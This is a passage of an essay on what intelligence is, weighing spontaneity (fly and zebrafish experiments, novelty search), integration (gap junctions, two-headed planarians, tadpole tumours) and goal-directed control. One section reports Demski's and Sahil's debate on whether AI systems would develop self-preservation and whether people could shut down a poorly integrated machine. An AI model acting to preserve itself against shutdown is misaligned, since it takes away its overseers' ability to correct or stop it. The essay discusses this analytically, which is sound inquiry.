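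Thurstone also used this to rank minds. The simplest organisms have to physically try things until something works. Other animals can use sight or smell to reject an action before it harms them. Children can do this with situations they only imagine, and adults can reject a whole type of action as "a bad policy" without picturing the details.

Thurstone's account partly supports Doctor and colleagues, because in it the specific goal takes shape during the act. But the wants are there from the beginning, and he says the biological function of intelligence is to satisfy them with as little risk as possible. He also describes intelligence as inhibition, or holding an impulse back, which is nearly the opposite of the cook's skill.

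In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao defines intelligence as "the ability to think interesting thoughts", which leaves out any practical function. He complains that most definitions treat thinking as a tool, which implies that we should stop thinking once we have what we want. He compares this to a sea creature that uses its brain when young to find a rock to settle on, then eats the brain once attached. People keep thinking when nothing depends on it, because they enjoy it. Rao calls this *autotelic*, meaning done as an end in itself.

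Rao accepts that curiosity probably evolved because it was useful, but he distinguishes what a behaviour is for from what keeps it going. People don't usually eat for the sake of nutrition, although that is why they evolved to enjoy eating.

Rao's account describes an important part of mental life, and a definition based on practical success would have trouble explaining why people do crosswords. But his account works less well as a definition. Rao says that "interesting" basically means enjoyable to think about, and since people enjoy different things, two observers could easily disagree about who is intelligent. An accountant's brilliant solution to a tax problem would not count as intelligent if the problem bored her. Rao also writes about "a mediocre intelligence" with interesting thoughts and "a stellar intelligence" with dull ones, so he must also be using some other measure of intelligence.

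### Flies with nothing to look at

Thurstone's claim that conduct starts in the organism is easier to test, at least in a small animal. If an experimenter keeps the animal's surroundings constant and it still behaves differently at different times, the differences must come from inside the animal.

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to copper hooks and had each one fly on the spot inside a drum for 30 minutes while a meter recorded how hard it was trying to turn left or right. For one group of 13 flies, the drum was plain white and didn't respond to anything they did. For two other groups of 13, the drum rotated in response to the fly's efforts, so the fly could steer. One of these groups saw a single black stripe and the other saw an even pattern. Even the flies in the white drum kept making sudden turns.

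Those turns could have been noise. Maye and colleagues tested what they call the robot hypothesis, that a brain converts inputs into outputs and any leftover variation is random error. They compared the timing of the turns with a series of increasingly elaborate random models.

In the simplest model, turns happen at random at a constant average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies left too many long gaps between turns to fit it. A second model, in which the average rate also varies at random, produces long gaps, but in no particular order. Maye and colleagues shuffled the flies' gaps and found that the shuffled sequences lacked a structure that the real ones had, so the timing of a fly's next turn depended partly on when it had turned before. They also tried a model with several linked random processes, in which timing depends on earlier turns too, but less than it did in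 the flies.

Finally, they used part of each record to forecast the rest, and found that nonlinear models forecast better than linear ones. Some nonlinear systems are hard to predict even though they follow fixed rules, because tiny differences grow quickly. Maye and colleagues concluded that noise contributes to the turns but isn't their main source, and that the fly's brain must contain some sort of "initiator". They didn't identify it, but tried to imitate it with a computer model of three connected generators. When they adjusted the model to turn like a fly, its output no longer showed the nonlinear pattern.

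*Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applies different measures to the tethered-fly experiment and also reports low randomness. Evidence from another species is more useful. *Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion* reports that young zebrafish in featureless surroundings swam in short bursts about every 1.2 seconds and tended to turn several times in one direction before switching. A fish that chose left or right at random each time would have shorter streaks.

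These results are good evidence that behaviour can start inside an animal, as Thurstone thought, but much weaker evidence that behaviour can occur without a goal. Maye and colleagues assume that their flies were trying to escape, and point out that a similar mixture of long and short gaps is mathematically the best way to search for scattered, rare things. The pattern of turns may therefore have served a purpose, even though nothing outside the fly prompted any particular turn.

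They suggest two other uses for spontaneous activity. A female house fly needs to turn unpredictably because a male can follow her with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds. Varied behaviour may also work like an intervention, letting an animal see what happens when it does something different and so discover which changes in its surroundings it can control.

### Searching without the goal

Pursuing a goal directly can make it harder to reach. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when we try to pull our fingers out. To escape, we first have to push them further in. A search that rewarded only visible progress would never find this solution.

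They tested this idea by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In each run, a computer program generated robots, chose some of them to copy with changes, and repeated the process for up to 250,000 trials. The goal-based version favoured robots that finished close to the exit. The alternative, *novelty search*, favoured robots that finished far from where other robots had finished:

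novelty(x) = the average of dist(x, y) over the k nearest earlier or current finishing points y

Here *dist* is the squared distance. Suppose k is 2. If a robot's two nearest neighbours are 3 and 4 units away, its novelty is (9 + 16)/2, or 12.5. If they are 10 and 20 units away, it is (100 + 400)/2, or 250, and the program is much more likely to copy that robot. The calculation does not involve the exit. Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that randomly chose which robots to copy.

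| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-based search | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-based search about 56,000. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, and goal-based search kept producing robots that got stuck in them. Novelty search moved on because it gave little reward for finishing in a dead end where several robots had already finished.

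Removing the walls shows how much novelty search depended on the maze. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 is too small to mean much. When the robots could leave, they could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, so there was little pressure to learn to navigate the corridors. So novelty search works well when few new behaviors are possible and most of them are useful.

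These are small mazes from 2011, but researchers have since applied related ideas to much more capable systems. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that modify their own code. It keeps an archive of earlier agents, including those that later versions outperform, and can use any of them as a starting point. When the researchers removed the archive, so that only the latest agent could produce the next, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. Like the finishing points in the maze, the archive keeps the search from narrowing to one promising line. But the system still measured each agent by the share of problems it solved, so the result is evidence for keeping options open but not for giving up goals.

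Purely goal-based methods are still common. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) argues that most systems for proposing scientific ideas assume a fixed objective, although scientists often change their goals when new evidence comes in. It recommends novelty search as one source of inspiration. That seems sensible, because answering the wrong question more efficiently won't get a scientist far.

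### Noise, and who decides what is new

Spontaneity is not enough for intelligence, because noise is spontaneous too. A radio between stations hisses without any goal, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. In the maze experiment, the version that chose robots at random was close to pure noise, and it solved the hard maze only 4 times in 40. It did no worse than the version that pursued the goal, but far worse than the version that pursued novelty.

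The flies' turns weren't mainly noise, so Maye and colleagues have a partial answer. But the weather is also nonlinear and hard to predict, and it isn't intelligent. Maye and colleagues think control over the variation is what matters. A house fly has to steer precisely when it is chasing a mate and move erratically when it is being chased, and evolution can adjust how much its behaviour varies in each case. This separates flies from the weather, but only because varying its behaviour helps a fly survive and breed. Doctor and colleagues can accept all of this, since they claim only that intelligence has an *element* of spontaneity.

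A different objection to novelty search is that somebody has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley compared where the robots finished because the task was to reach a particular place, and they say that the measure has to fit the task. If they had counted only how many times a robot spun round, it could have kept doing something new without leaving the start.

In the hard maze, they also tried a measure that treated two robots as the same if they finished equally far from the exit, even in completely different parts of the maze. With that measure, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Another measure divided the maze into 16 squares and ignored where in a square the robot finished. The search then took about 117,000 trials on average, over three times as many as before, but still nearly always succeeded. So a crude measure can work if it distinguishes distant places, but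 the researchers had to know that location mattered.

"Finish somewhere new" is also a goal that existed before the search began, but it is much less specific than "reach that exit". This is an advantage because the same instruction would work for many mazes, and nobody needs to know the route or even where the exit is.

A system that could revise its own idea of what is worth exploring would be more spontaneous than any of these. Some researchers go further and describe open-ended intelligence as a process in which agents and their goals form together. *Hyperagents* (2026) takes a small step in this direction. The earlier self-modifying coding system used a fixed, handmade procedure to decide what to improve, and the paper describes a successor that can modify that procedure too. People still choose the tasks for evaluating its agents.

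## Intelligence as integration into larger wholes

Doctor and colleagues write that a Bodhisattva becomes better at joining with others in larger intelligent systems, and does so more and more spontaneously. *Integration* means joining parts or agents so that they share information and concerns and act as a larger whole.

People make at least three claims about integration. Levin and other biologists hold that cells that share signals can pursue goals no single cell has. The AI theorists David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas think intelligence is the process through which agents and their goals take shape. A researcher known as Sahil argues that a capable machine also has to fit into its own body and into the network of people and institutions that look after things.

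### Signals without an owner

Cells often signal by releasing a chemical that another cell detects at its surface, so the message clearly comes from outside. Gap junctions, by contrast, are channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells and let small molecules and electric charge pass directly between them.

Doctor and colleagues give the example of an injury that causes a burst of calcium in one cell. The calcium spreads to the neighbours, which can't distinguish it from calcium released by their own injuries because it has "no metadata" on it. Several cells now carry the trace of an injury that happened to only one. A cell in such a group can't harm its neighbours without suffering the effects itself within seconds. The cells cooperate, even if each is as selfish as before, because the self, in Doctor and colleagues' terms, has grown to include the neighbours.

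They think cells' goals also grow when the cells join together. A lone cell works towards dividing in two, while a coupled group can work towards building a hand with the right number of fingers, a goal no single cell could have.

The calcium example explains how cells come to share information, but cells need more than shared information to make the right number of fingers. People in a crowd can all feel the same shove without knowing how many of them there are. To show that a group of cells has a goal, an experimenter has to disturb the group and see whether it returns to the same state. The experimenter must also change the coupling and see whether the group then returns to a different state, which would show that the goal depends on coupling.

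### Worms with two heads

Levin's laboratory did both with planarians, the flatworms that regrew their heads in barium. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head and a new tail. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut such pieces from genetically identical worms and kept them for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017). Octanol washes out of the tissue within about a day. Three weeks after the cut, they counted the heads and then cut the worms again.

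| Worms cut | Treatment after the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worms | Octanol | 25% of 593 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking worms from the first row | Plain water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking worms from the first row | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Two-headed worms | Plain water | 100 of 100 grew two heads |
| Two-headed worms | A drug that changes cell voltage | 34% of 102 went back to one head |

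All 100 of the two-headed worms regrew both heads after losing them. So having two heads had become a goal, in the sense of a state the body returns to, without any change to the genes.

Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) reports that nearly a quarter of the normal-looking worms grew a second head when they were cut weeks later in plain water. The researchers had first assumed that the octanol hadn't affected these worms. Two neighbouring pieces of the same worm could turn out differently, so it seems the worm had no settled target until it was cut.

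Durant and colleagues then looked for what stored the change. The altered worms matched ordinary ones in their stem cells and in the head and tail genes they checked, but differed in the voltage that every cell keeps across its membrane. A dye showed that the tails of altered worms had a voltage like that of a head. The drug in the last row of the table pushes the voltage the other way, and the worms it reset kept growing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting.

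This is good evidence that the voltage pattern guides regrowth, though the dye shows only the outermost layers of cells and an untested gene might also play a part. It is weaker evidence that gap junctions are special. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that drugs which change cell voltage directly or interfere with nerve signals can also produce two heads. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* mentions four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture. Such spontaneous cases are far too rare to explain a rate of 25%, but they suggest that octanol brings out a form the tissue could already make.

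The same treatment can also change the shape of a single head. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015) gave octanol to pieces of a planarian species with a pointed head. Some grew rounded or triangular heads, or heads with thick necks and cat-like flaps, much like those of three other species. Hexanol, a similar chemical that doesn't block gap junctions well, had no such effect. The new shapes were temporary, because the worms remodelled their heads within about 30 days.

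The heads matched some species better than others. On a scale where 0 means an identical shape, the cat-like heads were 0.09 from the species they resembled and 0.40 from the worm's own species. The rounded heads were 0.22 from the species they were supposed to match and 0.25 from the worm's own, but were closer (0.17) to the species with triangular heads.

These experiments show that coupling helps to determine *what* a body builds. They don't show that coupling makes the body better at building it, since the two-headed worms regrew their heads as reliably as ordinary worms regrow one. Nor is two heads a larger goal than one. If goals simply shrank as coupling weakened, we might expect cells in octanol to go back to looking after themselves, but most pieces still built a whole worm. (The block was only partial, and a longer or stronger one might have done more damage.)

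### Tumours in tadpoles

Doctor and colleagues cite cancer as an example of failed integration. If cells lose their gap junctions, they may go back to the concerns of single-celled life, treating the rest of the body as their environment and multiplying in ways that harm it.

Results from Levin's own laboratory seven years earlier were less clear-cut. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (2015), Chernet, Fields and Levin report injecting a human cancer gene into one side of frog embryos, about 35% of which developed tumours. The tumours remained connected to normal tissue. In all five embryos they checked, a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions spread from the tumour to normal tissue.

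They then added molecules that either blocked gap junctions or held them open.

| Change to the gap junctions | Change in share of embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
| Blocked on the side with the cancer gene | 6.6 points lower |
| Blocked on both sides | 5.8 points lower |
| Blocked only on the opposite side | 15.8 points lower |
| Held open on the opposite side or throughout | 6.4 to 11.4 points higher |
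| Held open on the side with the cancer gene | No significant change |

So blocking communication between cells *reduced* tumours, and it worked best on the side of the embryo without the cancer gene. Chernet and colleagues suggest that the two sides normally take turns sending each other an electrical signal that slows cell division. In their model, cells with blocked junctions respond less to the other side's signal and send a stronger one themselves, which restrains the tumour across the body. The researchers chose the model's assumptions to fit these results, so the fit alone is weak evidence for the model. But the model also predicted that the effect would depend on separating the injections left from right, not back from belly, and a further experiment confirmed this.

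Other evidence favours the simpler account that lost coupling promotes cancer. Chernet and colleagues cite mice that lack one gap junction protein and develop 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours, and they note that most clinically important tumour cells make less of the gap junction proteins. But they also cite breast cancers and melanomas that use gap junctions to spread. The effect of coupling therefore seems to depend on which cells it joins and what passes between them.

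### Before there is an agent

The worms with no settled target raise a problem for any definition that starts with an agent and its goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) mainly object that Legg and Hutter's definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment that exists independently of it, a goal that determines which states are better, and an ability to match actions to observations. All of these have to develop. An animal, for example, starts as one fertilised egg, and its boundary and goals form gradually.

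Suppose two children find a cardboard box. One climbs in, the other pushes, and soon they are pretending to drive a bus with a route and passengers. Neither had this goal when they found the box. Legg and Hutter could score the children on how well they play once the game has rules, but Weinbaum and Veitas think inventing the game also took intelligence. In their view, general intelligence starts before problem solving, with "the formation or identification of the problems to be solved".

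Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd to try to rescue the definition with a universal goal that includes every particular one, because whatever an agent did to serve some of those goals would frustrate others. An agent that wanted the room both hot and cold would have no reason to touch the thermostat. An agent has to favour some outcomes over others before it can act intelligently, and Weinbaum and Veitas argue that it may come to do so gradually.

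They also say that the definition leaves out environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals nobody can know in advance. That seems wrong as stated, because Legg and Hutter allow any environment that a program can describe, and a program can describe an opponent who reacts to everything the agent has done. But each of their environments has its rule for giving rewards from the start, so their framework does leave out the children's case, in which the standard of success forms during play.

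Weinbaum and Veitas call their alternative *open-ended intelligence* and define it as the process of making sense of things, through which objects, agents and goals first become distinct. It's hard to say who is making sense of things before there are any agents. They follow the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze in starting from a field with neither subjects nor objects, and they accept that the concept "can never be spoken of clearly". They point out that babies learn to talk though nothing they say at first is clear.

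The baby example fairly answers anyone who thinks that unclear things don't exist, but it doesn't help two people reach the same verdict about a machine. The definition also needs some way to exclude a river, which carves its own banks. Explaining how something comes about doesn't define it, either. Someone can explain how children grow tall without saying what "tall" means. Weinbaum and Veitas may not need to disagree, since they say they are asking what it means to *become* intelligent and describe their idea as a complement to the usual one.

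### The wrong temperature

Sahil starts with agents that already exist and asks what connects them to their surroundings. In *What, if not agency?*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2025) explains Sahil's ideas and says which of them he doubts.

If a cut becomes infected, the immune system usually deals with it before the person notices. If the infection gets worse, the person treats it, then relatives help, and then a physician does. Medical research and public health laws support the physician. Demski calls this a distributed network of care. Doctor and colleagues ask what a particular agent cares about. Demski thinks we can instead describe the network by asking which problems it can handle, without dividing it into separate agents. Someone can still fool, overpower or outrun the network.

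On this view, an AI is dangerous when it is outside the network. It might know what people value and still not be moved by it. Demski calls this indifference, using the word broadly enough to include hatred, since a man who hates his neighbour isn't moved by the neighbour's wishes in the way the neighbour would like.

Sahil argues that fitting a machine into anything, including its own hardware, is difficult. He challenges the common argument that a person's beliefs and desires depend only on the computation in her brain, and that a computer could run the same computation and therefore have the same beliefs and desires.

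Suppose a computer simulates a woman, including her body, in a copy of her bedroom. When she feels hot, she opens the simulated window and the simulated room cools down. But her survival now depends on the temperature of the computer's processor, which opening the window doesn't lower. Her concern about heat used to protect the body that kept her alive, and now it is directed at something else. So copying the computation hasn't preserved everything about what she wants.

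The obvious reply is that she could start checking the processor if someone told her where she is. Sahil answers that this concedes his point, because attaching her concern to the right temperature took extra work. Demski agrees that the example defeats some versions of the common argument, but he thinks the extra work would be small. He sees no reason yet why AI systems should take especially long to develop highly capable self-preservation.

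Two readers of the post add to these doubts. One notes that in a faithful simulation, heat in the bedroom could still kill the simulated woman, so she isn't worrying about the wrong temperature but has two to worry about. Another suggests giving an AI system readings of its processor temperature and battery health, and training it on tasks where those readings matter.

Sahil expects that sort of fix to fall short. In a summary of planned work, he argues that "plugging in" a part doesn't integrate it, and that the gaps left behind would let people shut down even a very clever machine. He and Demski have debated whether someone could download the ability to do kung fu. Sahil predicts that a person who did so without working to absorb it would suffer sudden kung fu seizures. The prediction is clear, but neither man has evidence about how much work integration takes.

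In his other argument, Sahil compares future AI systems to people born unable to feel pain. He says such people die younger than others, and know they ought to look after themselves but can't summon the motivation. If so, someone can be highly intelligent without an equally strong drive to stay alive, and an AI system might likewise know how to protect itself but never really try.

Demski doesn't know whether people with the condition do die younger, or whether lack of motivation would be the reason. Wikipedia's article on the condition suggests instead that they don't notice their injuries. A man who can't feel a hot pan may leave his hand on it because he doesn't notice the burn, even though he cares about his hand as much as anyone does.

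Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving him a glove that flashes when it gets too hot. If he only lacked information, he should now pull his hand away. If he lacked motivation, he would often see the flash and leave his hand where it was.

Whichever explanation is right, the example doesn't support a definition of intelligence as integration. Sahil uses it to show that a person can be intelligent while poorly integrated with his own body, so he must be treating the two as different things. His claim is about agency and self-protection. He also says he prefers the word "adaptivity" to "intelligence".

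### What the parts carry only together

Researchers can measure one kind of integration, called *synergy*, in bits. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the light is on when the switches are in different positions. If someone sets both switches at random, knowing the position of one doesn't help us predict whether the light is on, but knowing both gives us the one bit we need. Two thermometers side by side are *redundant*, because either one gives the same information.

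According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), redundancy dominates in the parts of the human cortex that handle sensation and movement, while synergy is concentrated in networks linked to higher cognition. Redundancy is much the same across primates, but humans have more synergy.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in large language models, which pass text through a stack of layers. The researchers compared the activity of pairs of components and found synergy in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Untrained networks with random settings didn't have this pattern.

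The pattern therefore appears during training, but so does nearly everything else a model can do, so its appearance alone can't show whether synergy produces ability. The researchers tested this more directly by giving some components of the models further training. Training the synergistic components improved performance significantly more than training the redundant ones when they used reinforcement learning, but not when they used supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of correct answers. Synergy thus seems to mark the components that matter for one way of improving a model. If ability simply consisted in synergy, we might expect to see the advantage with both kinds of training.

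Measuring pairs can also miss information that depends on three or more units. If a light had three switches and came on whenever an odd number of them were up, knowing the positions of any two would not help you predict whether it was on. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* explains that researchers use pairs because a full analysis of all the units is too large to compute.

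Synergy also makes a system more fragile: the same paper reports that synergistic information collapses under targeted damage, while redundant information degrades gradually. If one of two thermometers breaks, a thermostat can use the other, but if we can see only one of the staircase switches, we can't tell whether the light is on. A system that has to keep working despite faults needs some redundancy, even though redundancy adds nothing to the information its parts carry together. Synergy also isn't enough for intelligence, because the two staircase switches have as much synergy about the light as two switches can have, and the staircase light isn't intelligent.

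### A close village and a flood

Suppose nine villagers have to decide whether the river will flood tonight. They trust one another completely, share everything they hear and always act together. Each of them, judging alone, would be right 60% of the time. The first to look at the river announces her opinion, the others adopt it, and soon all nine are sure. The group is right no more often than one villager judging alone.

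Now suppose each villager looks at the river separately and writes down an answer before anyone speaks, and the village follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. The villagers care about one another as much as before and still act together, but they do better because they briefly shared less while forming their judgments.

Signals in the first village carry no mark of their origin, a feature that Doctor and colleagues admire in gap junctions. As a result, nobody in the village can tell nine separate sightings from one sighting repeated nine times. Unmarked signals may be ideal for making cells respond together to an injury, but they are poor for weighing evidence. Doctor and colleagues don't claim that more coupling is always better, and they write that much work remains on how best to connect parts so that a group becomes more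 intelligent and caring.

Being a single agent requires some integration. Nine people who never communicate or act together have nine opinions about the river, but they aren't a group whose intelligence we could assess. Some integration is therefore part of intelligence by definition, at least for anything made of parts. Beyond that minimum, integration looks more like a cause, which can either raise or lower intelligence. Pooling the written answers raises the village's success from 60% to 73%, and letting the first opinion spread unchecked brings it back down to 60%.

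## Whether care, spontaneity and integration are forms of control

The village that votes is better at avoiding floods, so a defender of the control view can say that integration matters only because it makes the village a better controller. The defender can say the same about care and spontaneity.

An agent that acts to reduce its stress is using negative feedback, as a thermostat does, so caring seems to be just having goals. According to the account in *The Teleological Mechanism*, something cares if it uses its own power to reach a state it is aiming for. That includes bacteria and many machines but excludes rocks and water. Doctor and colleagues even explain concern as being "willing and able to spend energy to monitor and control" something.

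When coupled cells build a hand, they form a larger controller with a larger goal. Spontaneous activity also fits the definition if it helps an agent get what it wants. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities, including knowledge, learning and perception, all serve to maximise reward. By the same reasoning, a fly's unprompted turns are useful because they help it escape or find food.

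Doctor and colleagues make it easier to reduce care to control, because they start from goal-directed activity and call the Bodhisattva's vow "a method for control". The reduction seems to work for stress and care, mostly because the definitions are broad. If a goal is any state towards which a system organises its behaviour, and care is spending energy on reaching such states, then care and goals occur together by definition. We could equally say that control is a form of care, since every controller has a gap to close between the current state and its goal. The definitions still measure different things, as the two garden machines showed.

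It can also be too easy to describe behaviour as control. If humming counts as a goal, someone who hums while washing up is achieving one. By that standard, a wildfire achieves the goal of burning a forest to ash. If any outcome can count as a goal, the control view excludes nothing, so its defenders have to explain where goals come from, what pursues them, and when a system really has one.

### Where goals come from

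One answer is that goals can themselves be controlled. A timer that lowers a thermostat's setting at night controls the thermostat's goal, and a person who wants a smaller bill controls the timer. Doctor and colleagues describe the vow similarly, as a commitment to the "goal of increasing one's goals". But if each level takes its goal from the level above, something still has to set the goal of the top level.

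If an agent's goals determine what it values, it can't use those values to choose its goals. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) call this a vicious circle in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. We could add a higher preference, perhaps for goals that don't take too much thought, but then we would need another preference to explain that one.

They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that we sort things by the purposes they serve. A mug and a jam jar needn't have anything essential in common, but a thirsty person groups them together because she can drink from either.

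Amir and colleagues apply this idea to whole *experiences*, which are sequences of actions and observations. A goal ranks probability distributions over these sequences, and the distributions it ranks equally form one *telic state*. Suppose six routes lead from a woman's house to the park. If she only wants to get there, all six belong to the same telic state and she can ignore the differences between them. If she also wants a coffee, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. In standard reinforcement learning, a designer describes the world first and then adds rewards. Here neither comes first, because the description changes with the goal.

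This suggests a way to choose between goals. Amir and colleagues prefer goals whose telic states an agent could reach with small changes to its current behaviour, a property they call *telic-controllability*. At the start of a chess game, "develop the pieces and control the centre" is a more useful goal than "checkmate the king", because players can't usually plan as far ahead as checkmate. If a telic state is out of reach, the algorithm inserts an intermediate one, which produces a new goal. Amir and colleagues think this may stop the regress, because being able to reach the states that matter is useful whatever the goal is.

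A defender of the control view can reply that an agent that picks goals by whether it can reach them is still selecting for control, as the name "telic-controllability" suggests. The algorithm also takes the agent's current goal as an input, so it revises goals but can't explain the first one. And controllability can't be the only criterion for choosing goals. An agent that ranked all experiences equally would have a single telic state and would always be in it, so its goal would be perfectly controllable even though it wanted nothing. Amir and colleagues avoid this by trading controllability off against how finely a goal divides up experience, but something, perhaps evolution, still has to determine how much weight to give fineness.

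A different proposal does without a final goal. It defines intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in past examples of the right thing, and it takes common-law courts as its model, since judges decide new cases mainly by following old ones. If A is a record of right actions and B is a possible continuation, then

P(B is right, given A) = M(B, given A)

Here M is the probability that an ideal predictor would give to B coming next. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis that fits the record and gives more weight to the simpler ones. (Like Legg and Hutter's score, M is impossible to compute exactly.)

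Some theories hold that the brain acts to avoid surprises, but a creature that wanted no surprises could sit in a dark room until it starved. The proposal has a good answer to this puzzle. A creature that follows precedent will leave the room, because its ancestors left places like that and any creature that stayed has no descendants. The proposal also discourages fanaticism. Pursuing an aim whatever the consequences is unlike most past examples of doing the right thing, so the proposal gives it a low probability of being right.

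But something has to determine which examples are right. For living things that is survival, and a defender of the control view can say that survival was already the goal. What counts as "the same thing" is also unclear. If someone changes abc to abd and asks us to do the same to ijk, most of us would probably answer ijl, but the example also fits the rule "replace the last letter with d", which gives ijd.

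That ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether following precedent really differs from pursuing a goal. Suppose a rat has always found food by turning left, and then watches someone move the food to the right. It should turn right if it is pursuing food, and left if it is following the precedent "turn left". If we redescribe the precedent as "go where the food is", both accounts predict a right turn, but we have more or less given the rat a goal. Under the proposal, agents can still contain goal-directed parts, but those parts can't work without something else to generate and interpret their goals.

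We can sometimes test whether a person has formed a new goal or found a new means to an old one. Suppose a man takes up running to lose weight. If running is only a means, he should stop once he discovers that it isn't making him thinner. If he carries on, and gets up early to do it, he has probably acquired a new goal. A defender of the control view could say that he now runs for pleasure, but he wasn't aiming at that pleasure when he started. Amir and colleagues mention larger changes of this kind, such as becoming a parent, which can change what someone wants in ways she couldn't have predicted.

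The word "predefined" seems to be the weakest part of the control view, and the view's defenders can drop it without losing much. The man controls his pace just as well when pursuing a goal he acquired last month. A goal has to exist before it can guide an action, but an agent can start acting before it has that goal.

### Whether control needs a controller

Doctor and colleagues say that the vow is a method of control compatible with the view that "singular and enduring control agents do not actually exist". The two are compatible because feedback doesn't require such an agent. Suppose that over ten years a householder replaces a thermostat's sensor, then its switch, then the furnace. None of the original parts is left, but the room has stayed at 20° apart from a few cold afternoons. The setting and the loop that connects the temperature to the furnace have lasted.

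Control doesn't need a centre either. If every radiator in a house has its own valve, the valves can keep the whole house at 20° even though no device measures its overall temperature. Doctor and colleagues similarly describe an agent as a self-reinforcing process and "not a thing". Amir and colleagues also want to shift attention from lasting, centralised agents to goals, which several people can share.

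Most versions of the control view do not require a central controller. Legg and Hutter score a policy, whether or not anyone inside the system is following it. In List's account, an intention has to make the difference to an action, and a pattern spread across many neurons can do that.

Yudkowsky's measure also relies on the system's own ranking of outcomes, and a system made of parts may not have a single ranking. Suppose three parts decide by majority vote, and they rank three outcomes as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The system as a whole has no best outcome, so we could measure each part's success but not the whole system's.

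The idea of control fails when it assumes an inner commander who specifies every act in advance. The definitions from Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky, and List don't require one, so the Buddhist criticism of a controlling self doesn't apply to them.

Doctor and colleagues go further and call the apparent self "devoid of causal efficacy". But an illusion can have effects, as when sailors change course to reach a nonexistent island on a map they trust. A woman who thinks of herself as someone who keeps her promises may get out of bed for an appointment she would rather miss. Doctor and colleagues could accept this, since they also describe the self as a model that agents construct. They could say that this model affects what she does, and that only the lasting individual it represents has no effect. If so, they and the defenders of the control view seem to disagree about what "controller" means.

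### Whether a goal is in the system or in the description

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its moves by tracing its electrical signals (the physical stance) or by working through its program (the design stance), but both would take far too long. The player does better to assume that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the position, and then work out its best move. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. For him, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer tries to predict its behaviour.

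Sutton relies on this idea to explain what it means to have a goal. In Matuschak's summary, a house's resident understands the thermostat best as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it should think about its mechanism. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and having goals depends on the observer, then intelligence seems to depend on the observer too.

An observer can choose which strategy to try, but that choice doesn't determine whether the strategy works. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although we can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts. He compares this with astrology. If we could predict some people's behaviour from their birth dates, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there aren't any.

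*The intentional stance* quotes a later passage in which Dennett says that human affairs contain patterns that absorb physical disturbances. For example, if a woman has promised to be home by seven and her car breaks down, she will probably take the bus. Someone who knew about her promise but not about the car could predict that she would get home.

The trouble is that the strategy works on too many things. An electrician told Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, explaining that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. Doctor and colleagues go at least as far. They write that particles have "nano-goals" and that a beam of light wants to reach its target by the path that uses the least energy. (Physicists usually say the least time.)

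*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* usefully limits talk of goals to cases where it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different senses, and no chemical explanation covers all of those behaviours and nothing else. A single mechanism explains everything a particular thermostat does, so mentioning its desire for 65 degrees Fahrenheit adds little. The same seems true of lightning and wildfires. McCarthy could reply that the goal unifies the many kinds of thermostat, which is why he thought it worth mentioning.

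Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose a frame by how useful it is, but they would still call this a choice. One of their arguments comes from research on inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because a system that is indifferent to every outcome has no reason to do anything other than what we saw it do. Ruling this out requires an extra assumption about which rewards are plausible. Experiments also help, since a system that keeps returning to the same state after we disturb it is hard to predict if we assume it doesn't care where it ends up.

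*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that this approach would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes a condition on a system's internal processing instead. A system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this condition because its rules never change.

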